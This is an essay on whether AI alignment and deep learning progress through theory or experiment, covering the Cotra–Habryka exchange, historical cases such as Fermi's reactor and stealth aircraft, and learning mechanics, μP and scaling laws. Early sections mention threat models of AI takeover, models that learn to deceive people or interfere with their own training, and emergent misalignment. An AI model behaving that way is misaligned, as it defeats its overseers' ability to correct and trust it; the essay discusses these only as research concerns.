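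The list is impressionistic. It includes astronomy before the telescope, but Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements to find that planets move in ellipses. His discovery still supports relying on data over argument, though it shows that a field can make progress without a new instrument. Millidge feared that alignment research was already forming schools of thought, even though machine learning gives it a steady supply of evidence.

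### Which experiments would change anyone's mind

The odds formula implies that an experiment settles a dispute only if the two sides expect different results, and in alignment such experiments have been hard to find. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that training a powerful system on human feedback would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. She admitted that she couldn't easily describe a realistic experiment on the models of the day that would change her mind much. Those models weren't aware enough of their situation to behave well merely because it earned approval, so both she and her critics expected them to behave well.

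An exasperated reader complained that machine learning relied entirely on experimental results, while people in AI safety denied that they could learn anything from experiments until it was too late. He wanted them to build demonstrations, such as an artificial agent that learns to deceive people.

In her reply, Cotra agreed with him more than he had expected. She thought the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of takeover was empirical, whether measured by hours of work or by credit for the result. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research. The main exception was ARC's, and she noted that she was married to its founder, Christiano. She saw more room for experiments that take the risk as given and try to reduce it than for experiments that might settle whether it exists. Experiments of the first kind include having non-experts supervise a model on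 a hard task and then asking experts how well the supervision worked, or training a model on inputs designed to make it fail.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate takes place, objected that theory had identified the problem. He said that nearly everyone working on AI risk, including Cotra, had entered the field because of abstract arguments about what capable systems might do. Cotra agreed that those arguments had mattered a great deal, but compared them to the founder of a company, who often owns about 10% of the shares once the company is large. She also distinguished arguments that show there is a problem from attempts to solve it. She valued the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, well above logical inductors or work on embedded agency.

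In this exchange Habryka is right about the past, and his point has some bearing on the future too, since an experimenter who had never heard the arguments wouldn't know to look for deception. But it doesn't follow that more theory is the best next step, because people can need an argument to find a question and then need data to answer it.

Habryka's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, was that empirical alignment research over the previous five years had mostly made AI systems more capable. He thought it had made almost no progress on alignment, except in work on seeing inside networks. He hadn't got much insight from the leading papers and didn't know many people who had. Someone replied that insight was the wrong thing to look for. If AI systems that criticise each other's outputs will one day help people catch dangerous ones, somebody has to spend years getting the method to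 work, and the early papers will be dull. In the same way, a company can improve its management without teaching economists anything about management in general. That may be true, but it makes the research hard to judge, because a method that leads nowhere would also produce dull papers.

Millidge wanted researchers to deliberately produce and measure the feared behaviours in models too weak to do harm. His list included deception, developing goals of their own in training, and interfering with their own training. Experiments can also reveal behaviours that nobody had listed, such as emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it misbehave much more widely.

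### The bitter lesson and the charge of alchemy

Machine learning researchers had been having a similar argument about capability. The best-known statement of the case for experiment is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw the same pattern repeat over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while. Then computation became cheaper, and a general method that could use more of it did far better.

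The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go using search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computation grows. He thought researchers should build systems that can discover things and stop building in what people have already discovered.

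The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. Convolutional networks, which Sutton counted as a success for learning, work well on images partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the network's structure and collect and label its training data. On this view, the system still contains human knowledge, which is now in its structure and training data.

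Even if Sutton is right, his lesson is only about how to make systems more capable. It warns against building theories of the mind into programs, but someone could follow it completely and still want a theory of what the resulting network has learned or how it will behave. Sutton also did not discuss whether a system has the goals its developers intended.

Ali Rahimi said at the field's main conference in December 2017 that machine learning had become alchemy, by which he meant that its methods could work without being understood. He was accepting an award for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. Alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, glass-making and the dyeing of cloth, he said, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems used in health care or public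 debate.

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that understanding was good, but so was inventing methods that work, and that inventions usually come first. He warned that demanding theory too early had already led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade, despite evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed. Many had turned instead to methods with better theoretical guarantees, including the kernel methods that Rahimi's prize-winning paper was about.

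Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the insult suggests. Rahimi had asked for simple experiments as well as simple theorems, so that researchers could find out why a technique works, and he didn't propose that engineers should wait. LeCun's example of the neglected networks is serious because it shows that putting theory first slowed progress in the same field. But that progress was in capability, and some people who want more theory for the sake of safety would not object to slowing it.

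LeCun supported his claim with examples of inventions that came before the related theory: the telescope before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. The order can change if an invention is paired with a different theory. Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any, and Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

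### Steam before thermodynamics

The steam engine fits LeCun's claim best, and Millidge uses it too. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder and a jet of cold water condensed it, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The next charge of steam then had to reheat the cylinder. In 1765, James Watt saw that he could condense the steam in a separate vessel and keep the cylinder hot, which saved most of the wasted fuel.

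Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave thermodynamics a sound basis around 1850, and Josiah Willard Gibbs extended it in the 1870s. Carnot's theory came 59 years after Watt's work, and Gibbs's came more than 160 years after Newcomen's.

Carnot's theory gave engineers something that tinkering could not, which was a limit. He showed that the best possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which an engine works. In later notation, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, it is

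$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

An engine that takes in steam at 100°C (373 K) and gives off heat at 20°C (293 K) can turn at most 21% of the heat into work, however well built it is. With steam at 180°C, the limit rises to 35%. Engineers in Cornwall had already found that higher-pressure steam, which is also hotter, saved fuel, so here too the theory explained an existing practice. Carnot even derived his result while wrongly believing that heat was a kind of fluid.

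But the inventors had some science to draw on. Newcomen's engine depended on the weight of the atmosphere, which scientists had demonstrated in the previous century, though it isn't clear how much of their work he knew. Watt arrived at his condenser by measuring how much steam a model engine used. He found that it was several times the volume of the cylinder, and worked out where the heat was going. His work combined experiment with reasoning about heat, a subject he discussed with the chemist Joseph Black.

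Other inventions also came before the theory that explained them. Nicolas Appert preserved food in sealed containers about fifty years before germ theory explained why it kept, and people fermented food and drink for thousands of years without knowing about microbes. Henry Bessemer developed his process for making steel in the 1850s, long before chemistry and materials science could fully explain it.

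### Relativity, reactors and stealth

In *PSA* (June 2026), Nguyen and peterbarnett pointed out that almost nobody in AI safety was working directly on aligning superintelligent systems. Most people were evaluating current models, assessing risks, designing controls or doing related work. In the discussion that followed, one participant said that science normally goes this way. He claimed that since the eighteenth century, people had built every new science and major branch of science by trial and error with a narrow understanding, and that the deep theory had usually come much later. Others offered general relativity, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft as counterexamples.

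One of them also proposed asking whether people could still have made an invention if theory had been arbitrarily difficult, or if experiment had. This is a better test than asking which came first, because something can come first without being necessary. For the steam engine the answer is clear, since people built it without thermodynamics but could not have built it without trying things out.

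General relativity is the purest case of theory, but it relied on measurement more than its reputation suggests. Albert Einstein started in 1907 from the principle that a person in a small closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration, and he reached his final equations in 1915. A century later, physicists detected the gravitational waves he had predicted. But his starting principle rests on the observation that all bodies fall at the same rate, which experimenters had measured very precisely. Einstein also checked his theory against the orbit of Mercury, which shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated this extra shift from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. In November 1915, a week before he presented the final equations, an improved version gave 43.

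Einstein developed general relativity from very little data, all of which already existed, so he could have done the work even if new experiments had been impossibly expensive. Nobody could have found the theory by trial and error. However, general relativity is not a technology, and engineers could have managed without it in its main practical use, satellite navigation. Relativity predicts how much faster clocks on the satellites run than clocks on the ground, but engineers could have measured the difference and corrected for it without knowing the theory.

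The first nuclear reactor was a dangerous technology. The participant who had made the historical claim initially said that physicists had no developed theory of reactors when they built the Chicago Pile in 1942. Someone replied that physicists understood chain reactions well by then and had already invented control rods. He corrected himself and said the claim applied to the experimental piles of 1939 to 1941, when physicists knew only the basic facts that splitting a uranium nucleus releases between one and three fast neutrons and that light atoms such as carbon can slow them down.

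The central idea in reactor theory is the reproduction factor $k$, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. After $g$ generations, $N_0$ neutrons have become

$$N_0 \, k^g$$

After a thousand generations, almost no neutrons are left if $k$ is 0.99, but there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start if it is 1.01. Nobody could calculate $k$ from first principles, because it depends on how readily each kind of nucleus absorbs neutrons and on trace impurities. Enrico Fermi's group therefore built a series of piles too small to sustain a reaction and measured how the number of neutrons fell off inside them. The first result implied that even an infinitely large pile of that design would have a $k$ of only 0.87. The physicists got purer materials, improved the arrangement and measured again. When they built the full pile in December 1942, it became critical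 at close to the size Fermi had predicted.

On the proposed test, the reactor needed both theory and experiment. Physicists needed measurements to find $k$. They might have gone on stacking uranium and graphite without theory, but they would not have known what to measure in the small, safe piles or how to use those measurements to tell when a larger pile would become dangerous.

The participant who proposed the test thought that if experiments had been prohibitively expensive, the atomic bomb could still have been built at perhaps ten to a hundred times the cost, but that it could not have been built without theory. The claim about theory is plausible. The claim about experiments goes too far if they include measuring how nuclei absorb and release neutrons, since the designers needed those numbers. It is much more plausible if they include only tests of the whole device. Scientists never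 tested a complete uranium bomb before using one on Hiroshima, because they trusted their calculations and their measurements of the parts. They trusted the more complicated plutonium design less, and tested it in July 1945.

### How theory changed the shape of aircraft

There is a more detailed record for stealth aircraft. A radar sends out radio waves and detects what comes back. An aircraft's radar cross section, $\sigma$, measures how strongly it returns them, and the greatest distance $R$ at which a given radar can detect it follows the rule

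$$R \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

Halving an aircraft's radar cross section shortens the distance at which radar can detect it by only 16%. Reducing that distance to a tenth takes a ten-thousandfold reduction in cross section. Trial and error works poorly here because a designer can make many real improvements in a row and still have an aircraft that the enemy detects in time.

Aronstein (1996), in *The Development and Application of Aircraft Radar Cross Section Prediction Methodology*, describes how designers tried to make aircraft harder to detect by radar. They first covered aircraft with materials that absorb radio waves, with little success. In the late 1950s they built ranges to measure the reflections from models, and began changing the shapes by trial and error. The A-12, a spy plane that first flew in 1962, reflected much less than ordinary aircraft but still enough to be detected.

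Intuition helped designers remove the largest reflections, which come from surfaces that face the radar like a mirror. It misled them about the next largest, which come from edges, where waves diffract (scatter as they meet a sharp change in the surface). In 1972 and 1973, designers at McDonnell Douglas chose a smoothly blended shape with no straight edges. But a curved edge nearly always has some point at right angles to the radar beam, and that point sends waves straight back. Long straight edges work better because each returns a strong signal in only a few directions, and designers can angle the edges so that these signals miss the radars that matter most.

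The mathematics behind this was old. Arnold Sommerfeld solved Maxwell's equations exactly for an infinite wedge in the 1890s. In the 1950s Joseph Keller and, in the Soviet Union, Pyotr Ufimtsev used his solution to calculate how the edges of more complicated objects scatter waves. The US Air Force translated Ufimtsev's book in 1971, and the engineer Denys Overholser saw how to use it. According to Lockheed Martin's obituary, *Denys Overholser* (2026), his program ECHO 1 could predict an aircraft's radar reflections before anyone built the aircraft. In April 1976 Lockheed and Northrop tested models designed with diffraction in mind, and both had far lower radar cross sections than any earlier design. Lockheed's test aircraft flew the next year and led to the F-117A. An Air Force officer who managed the project told Aronstein that no other company had come close.

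Theory clearly made the difference here. Designers had been able to test models for more than fifteen years, but they had lacked a way to calculate diffraction. Although nobody can know whether far more trial and error would have succeeded, the record supports the participant who said that stealth needed theory.

His claim that the aircraft would also have been possible without experiments, at ten to a hundred times the cost, is weaker. Aronstein explains that the theories failed at corners where several edges meet, and that the common ones missed waves that travel along a surface and return from its far end. Engineers had to treat engine inlets, cockpits and even small probes separately, and Aronstein recommends checking predictions against models throughout the design. Lockheed built a second test aircraft to check the radar signature. A design made only on paper might have overlooked one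 reflection large enough to cancel the reductions made elsewhere.

### What the history can't settle

LeCun and Millidge recalled inventions that came before their theories, and their opponents recalled exceptions, but nobody in this argument drew cases at random. One participant in the discussion of *PSA* estimated that 99% of more than a hundred branches of science had begun with trial and error, but he gave no list. He also set stealth aside as too minor a technology to count. Whether theory or experiment came first also depends on which product is chosen, and both sides used rockets as an example. People in China built rockets centuries before anyone had a theory of rocket flight, while the theory of how a rocket could reach orbit came decades before one did.

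The case for experiment first also depends on what counts as theory. "Trial and error informed by a narrow understanding" describes Watt, Fermi and the designers of the A-12, but it is so broad that hardly anything could count against the claim. If a physicist who knows about neutron multiplication has only a narrow understanding, then so does almost every experimenter in history. On a stricter reading, in which experimenters work without general principles, Fermi's reactor is a clear counterexample. The cases better support the more modest claim that people rarely get far with untested theory but often get far with theory that is incomplete or partly wrong.

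Even a fair sample would not resolve the worry about irreversible harm. An explosion at Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, but others could continue the work and improve on it. Millidge concedes that a fifty-year gap between the first superintelligent systems and a full theory of them would probably doom us. He still thinks practical methods, improved step by step on weaker systems, might align stronger ones before anyone understands why the methods work.

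Some of his opponents accept his account of the history but reject his conclusion. One wrote in the discussion of *PSA* that theory without experiment has a poor record, but that testing methods on a superintelligence means building one, which he expected to kill everyone. He preferred theory, which probably won't work, to experiment, which he thought was certain to end in disaster. Someone replied that people can experiment on weaker systems, and that nobody can hold back the stronger ones forever.

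The test imagines that experiments are arbitrarily expensive, which is close to the real situation for people who think there would be no second attempt with a superintelligence. Fermi's reactor shows that people can succeed under a similar condition if they can learn enough about the dangerous experiment from cheaper and safer ones. But Fermi knew that the danger began when $k$ passed 1, and he could track $k$ as it approached 1. Alignment researchers don't know which property of a weak model to measure, or at what value a stronger model would stop behaving like the weak one.

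Millidge's position depends on methods tested on weaker models also working on stronger ones. If they don't, he would try to contain a powerful system long enough to find out why, though he admits this carries more risk than he would like. If containment fails too, he shares the theorists' pessimism. The only course left would be to build a general theory of intelligence and human values from whatever evidence machine learning, neuroscience and psychology had supplied, and to get alignment right on the first attempt.

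## The case for theory built from measurement

A third group of researchers hopes to use measurements made during training to find numbers that do for neural networks what the reproduction factor did for Fermi's reactor. Simon and colleagues made the case for this approach in April 2026, claiming that a mathematical theory of training is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that describe how things move under forces, with the weights as the moving object and the gradient as the force.

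Proponents of learning mechanics want a theory of average behavior that predicts how a typical network performs on typical data, in numbers that an experiment could contradict. The classical guarantees described earlier hold for any data source, so they have to cover random labels as well as photographs of cats, and therefore reveal little about how a network performs on the photographs. Physicists treat gases in terms of averages too. Nobody can follow every molecule, but a calculation for infinitely many of them gives the pressure of a real gas quite accurately.

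A theory can predict a model's average loss perfectly and still miss a failure that happens on one input in a billion, which is the kind of failure that worries ARC. Simon and colleagues list firm foundations for safety work among their goals, but a theory of averages can't provide those foundations alone.

They give five kinds of evidence. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Large networks become simpler to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity. Simple laws connect some of the quantities that people measure in training. Theorists have worked out how to set certain hyperparameters. And very different networks often end up alike. For example, two image generators with different designs can produce almost the same picture when they start from the same noise. The work on hyperparameters has had the clearest practical use, and it grew out of the work on wide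 networks.

### A network that can be solved exactly

Suppose we remove the nonlinear step from every unit of a network. The network can now only multiply and add, so it can't compute anything a single layer couldn't, however many layers it has. But it learns differently from a single layer, because the weights in successive layers multiply one another.

The smallest example has one input $x$, which passes through a weight $a$ and then a weight $b$, so the output is $abx$. Say the right answer is $sx$, and write $u$ for the product $ab$. The network has finished learning when $u = s$. Gradient descent on the squared error, in very small steps, changes $a$ at the rate $b(s-u)/\tau$ and $b$ at the rate $a(s-u)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is large when the learning rate is small. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, then

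$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2u(s-u)}{\tau}$$

The factor $u$ on the right comes from having two layers. While both weights are tiny, changing either one hardly affects the output, so $u$ grows slowly. Growth speeds up as $u$ increases, then slows as the error shrinks. A single layer lacks this factor, so its weight changes at the rate $(s-u)/\tau$, which is fastest at the start.

The time for $u$ to get from a starting value $u_0$ to half of $s$ is

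$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

With $u_0 = 0.001$, a component of strength 1 takes about $3.45\tau$ to reach half its final value, and one of strength 4 takes about $1.04\tau$, so the network learns the strong one 3.3 times faster. This ratio approaches four as the starting weights get smaller. A single layer would take $0.69\tau$ for both. The weak component also goes through a long plateau, reaching only 3% of its final value in the first half of the $3.45\tau$.

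In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed that a linear network with many inputs and outputs splits into independent pieces that each follow this equation. Each piece links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and $s$ measures how strongly the training data link them. The result is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the task in a particular way.

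They tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each. The items were the tips of a branching tree, and those on nearby branches shared more features. In data like these, the strongest components are broad distinctions, such as that between plants and animals, and the network learns them first. The formula also fitted linear networks with small random starting weights and was a reasonable approximation for a network with a smooth nonlinear step (the tanh function). According to *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks reproduce some patterns in how infants' concepts develop, including this progress from broad categories to narrow ones.

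So some real networks learn things in the same order as linear networks, with the same alternation of plateaus and sudden improvements. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The timing doesn't match in general. Saxe and colleagues warned that the close match they found was probably specific to their task, and that the solution should fail once a network leaves the nearly linear phase at the start of training. Linear networks also can't represent most of the functions people train networks to compute.

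The same mathematics predicted that a very deep linear network would need only a limited number of extra training steps compared with a shallow one, if its starting weights pass signals along without distorting them. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks on handwritten digits, at depths from 3 to 100. As depth increased, the number of steps levelled off and the best learning rate fell in proportion to one over the depth, as predicted. With a common kind of random starting weights, however, the number of steps kept growing. The theory explained why: multiplying many such random matrices stretches a few directions enormously and squashes the rest. The extra steps disappeared when the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect.

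Diaz-Rodriguez lists this paper among examples of idealised theory, whose consequences for modern models often go unstated. This is slightly unfair, since the paper reports many tests. But those tests used small networks, and nobody can use the formula to calculate when a language model will learn long division.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. Theorists found that very wide networks can train in two ways. With the usual scaling of the weights, each weight moves less as the network gets wider. These many small movements still add up to a large change in the output, but the hidden units compute almost the same thing after training as before. This is the linearised network described earlier, and researchers call such training lazy. If the last layer's weights are smaller, the other weights have to move further to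 change the output as much, and the hidden units adapt to the data. Researchers call this rich training, or feature learning.

The effect also appears in small networks. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a network 200 units wide learned to imitate one with three units. With its output multiplied by 30, the wider network's weights barely moved, though the loss still fell. With its output multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those three units.

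To keep training rich as the width grows, the learning rate has to change with it, and a short calculation shows how. Many developers train language models with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, $\eta$. Consider a hidden unit that adds up signals from the $n$ units in the layer before. Its starting weights are random, so the signals partly cancel. The changes made in training don't cancel, because each weight moves in whichever direction lowers the loss. The total change in the unit's input is therefore proportional to $\eta \times n$. Now write the learning rate as a constant times a power of the width:

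$$\eta = \eta_0 \, n^{c} \qquad \text{so that the change is proportional to} \qquad \eta_0 \, n^{1+c}$$

If $c$ is greater than $-1$, the change grows with width and wide networks become unstable. If $c$ is less than $-1$, the change shrinks towards zero as width grows, and the hidden units stop learning. Only $c = -1$ keeps the hidden units changing at the same rate at every width.

The first layer's weights need a different power, $c = 0$, because the number of inputs doesn't depend on the width of the network. This is why no single learning rate suits a wide network. A rate low enough to keep the hidden layers stable leaves the first layer almost untrained.

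Working through every layer in this way gives the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, the rule for scaling up hyperparameters mentioned earlier. Besides setting the learning rates, μP starts the output weights smaller and changes one scaling factor in the attention layers of a transformer (the usual design for language models). Once the powers are right, the constant $\eta_0$ should have about the same best value at every width. An engineer can then find it on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a wide one.

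### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tried this on a range of models. With standard settings, the best learning rate for a simple image network shifted roughly tenfold as its width went from 256 to 8,192, and the narrow network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest. Under μP, the best rate did not shift. They then tuned small models and copied the settings to large ones without adjusting them.

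| Large model | Small model tuned | Comparison | Comparison result | Result with copied settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Tuning the large model with the same computation | 35.00 (median score) | 35.33 (median score) |
| Translation, 211 million | 15 million | Tuning the large model with the same computation | 25.69 (best score) | 26.42 (best score) |
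| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Published settings | 1.731 (loss) | 1.683 (loss) |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Original settings, trained again | 2.03 (loss) | 1.98 (loss) |

In the first translation experiment, the same amount of computation allowed 5 trials on the large model or 64 on the small one, and searching on the small model mostly improved reliability. The worst quarter of searches on the large model ended with translation scores of 33.62 or below, compared with 35.27 or below for searches on the small one. In the second translation experiment, more than half the searches on the large model found no settings at which training worked. Copying settings between sizes without μP also made training fail on both translation tasks and on BERT.

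For GPT-3, the search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. For BERT-large, it used about as much as one full training run, though the same search also covered a smaller BERT.

Yang and colleagues reported flaws in the GPT-3 comparison. The retrained baseline mistakenly used a different kind of attention from the new model. The new model also kept diverging, so they trained it with more precise arithmetic than the baseline. Some of the improvement may come from these differences. The new model did worse than the original GPT-3 on one language test when both saw a few examples first (74.7% against 79.1%), although it did better on most of the others they reported.

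They also found limits to what transfers. Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, depend on the amount of data as well as model size, so we shouldn't expect them to transfer. The best scale for the starting weights didn't transfer well between models of different depths. The small model also had to be big enough, with a width of at least about 256 for language models.

They also could not fully explain why the method is useful. The small model has to be similar enough to the large one to have the same best learning rate, but if the two were alike in every way, there would be no reason to train the large one. In practice, the best learning rate settles at modest widths while the loss keeps improving. The theory of infinitely wide networks doesn't explain why the learning rate settles so much faster than the loss. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a few statistics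 of the network stabilise early and largely determine the best settings. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across widths, though that proof covers only linear networks.

In the largest independent test, *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) trained transformers with up to 10 billion parameters and found that the learning rate transferred in most settings. In the standard set-up, the best rate fell 16-fold as the width rose 16-fold, as the calculation above implies for hidden layers. (The true fall may be larger, because the lowest rate tried was the best one for the widest model.) Using the small model's best rate on the widest standard model raised its loss from 2.74 to 7.25. But the rates tried were four times apart, so the tests could easily have missed a twofold drift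 in the best rate. Transfer failed in some common designs, including those with trainable scaling factors in the normalisation layers or the usual kind of weight decay.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, turned out to matter a great deal. In the usual version, the amount of shrinkage depends on the learning rate, so μP reduces both in wide networks. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson et al., 2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, good transfer depended on a version of weight decay that doesn't depend on the learning rate and in effect cancels μP's scaling. However, *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that standard networks with changes to their embedding and attention layers transfer reliably without weight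 decay.

So μP often gives the right answer, but partly for reasons other than the ones that led theorists to it. This matters when applying it to new settings. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) describes particle physics networks that became clearly unstable when the learning rate was carried over to large sizes. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a rate tuned on a small image model worked on larger ones of similar depth but not on a much deeper one. Engineers often combine the theory with rules found by measurement. For instance, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses μP for width and a fitted cube-root rule for the length of training.

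### Laws found before their explanations

Simon and colleagues also count regularities that people noticed before anyone could explain them, as Kepler found the shape of the planets' orbits before Newton explained it. Some already have a good explanation. Picture the loss as a valley and let $\lambda$ be its curvature in the steepest direction, which researchers call the sharpness. If $x$ is the distance from the bottom, one step of gradient descent takes it to

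$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 90$, the factor is $-0.8$, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With $\lambda = 110$, the factor is $-1.2$ and each step lands further away. The boundary is at $\lambda = 2/\eta$, here 100. When researchers in 2021 computed each gradient on the whole training set, the sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there, although one would expect training either to stay well below the boundary or to fail. Later theorists worked out that the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions of the loss. Models built on this idea now closely follow the weights' path in realistic networks. However, they mostly cover training on the full dataset at every step, and nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises.

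Scaling laws have had far more influence, with much less explanation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and its computation, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. A common form of the law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. The constants come from fitting the curve to many training runs. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, making the model ten times as large would halve the second term, and halving it again would take another factor of ten.

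Developers use the law to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more data. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Minimising $L$ with that product fixed gives a best model size that grows as the budget to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and a best amount of data that grows as the budget to the power $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha = \beta$, both grow as the square root of the budget, so with four times the computation, developers should train a model twice as large on twice as much data.

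Kaplan and colleagues had recommended training very large models on fairly little data and stopping well before convergence. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

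*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the early part of many training runs instead of from finished ones. Chinchilla had about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the correction was worth between 1.75 and 4 times as much computation, with the larger gains for larger models. (It applies only to the cost of training. Developers often train a small model on far more data than this, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.)

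This episode supports the case for experiment as much as the case for theory. Following a curve that fit the data over seven orders of magnitude was still an expensive mistake, and more training runs exposed it without help from theory. But a theory that predicted the exponents in advance might have prevented the mistake.

No theory can yet do that reliably in realistic settings, and one of the proposed explanations shows the difficulty. Suppose text contains a huge number of patterns, and not knowing the $k$-th commonest one adds to the loss in proportion to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If a model has room for the $N$ commonest patterns, the rest contribute roughly

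$$\int_N^\infty k^{-(1+\alpha)} \, dk = \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

which is the law that people observe. The model may learn each pattern quite suddenly, as in the linear network, but so many small steps at different times look like a smooth curve. To predict $\alpha$, however, somebody would have to list the patterns in human text and say how common each is, and nobody knows how to do that without training a model first.

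Other explanations derive a power law from the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, or from the way networks pack many features into few units. Since each yields a power law, we can't use the shape of the curve to choose between them. The exponents could distinguish these explanations, but may also depend on the network's design and the training algorithm. Simon and colleagues treat predicting the exponents as a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

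### Is the theory useful?

*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that there will probably be some theory of this kind but finds the case for its breadth and usefulness much weaker. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has so far mostly led to more work within the field, explaining things that experimenters already knew. The notable exception is the scaling of hyperparameters. Even there, the reviewer says, people could have found the rules by experiment or from a toy model, and engineers told the reviewer that the academic theory had not helped them with large language models.

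The toy-model point is correct. The derivation of $c = -1$ above took one paragraph, and Yang and colleagues introduce the problem with a two-layer linear network whose output, after a single training step, grows in proportion to width. But a toy model is also theory, in the sense of a mathematical model that yields a prediction. The objection applies to the more advanced mathematics, which theorists used to argue that μP is the only scaling that allows this kind of transfer. Someone who only wants to train a network doesn't need that argument.

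Experiment alone may not have been enough. Engineers can measure how the best learning rate falls with size and fit a curve to it, which *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) describes as a common approach. But fitting one learning rate for the whole network leaves the imbalance between layers in place. Yang and colleagues found that wide networks with standard scaling, even at their best learning rate, did worse than μP networks of the same width, so an engineer who adjusted only that rate would never have found the better setting.

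Reports conflict on whether theory helps in practice. Kosson and colleagues call μP a cornerstone of efficient training for large language models, while the engineers the reviewer mentions say that academic theory hasn't helped them. Neither report is good evidence. Researchers tend to emphasise the importance of what they study, and the reviewer doesn't say how many engineers there were or where they worked. Simon and colleagues list other applications of theory, such as tracing a model's outputs to particular training examples and designing new optimisers. The second example is doubtful, because Simon and colleagues also say it remains unclear why some optimisers work better than others.

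They reply to several other doubts. One is that capable people have worked on a theory for decades without finding it. They answer that deep learning's successes are recent, that theorists now have far more to measure, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another is that the theory covers only very simple systems compared with a language model. They concede that extending it to language models will take a long time, but say that theories of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. μP supports this point, since it helps to set learning rates without explaining a model's outputs. They also answer people who expect AI systems to work out the theory themselves, chiefly by saying that human experts will stay involved for some time.

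### What a network has learned

Another doubt is that people mostly care about a model's behaviour, which is far removed from its gradients. Simon and colleagues expect the study of networks to need counterparts to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, which identifies the internal parts and steps that produce a trained network's behaviour, would be the biology. Work on a model's abilities, personality and goals would be the psychology.

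The reviewer thinks even this comparison is too generous to learning mechanics, which isn't meant to find the algorithm inside any particular network and so couldn't be used to audit one. In a reply to a comment, the reviewer adds that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

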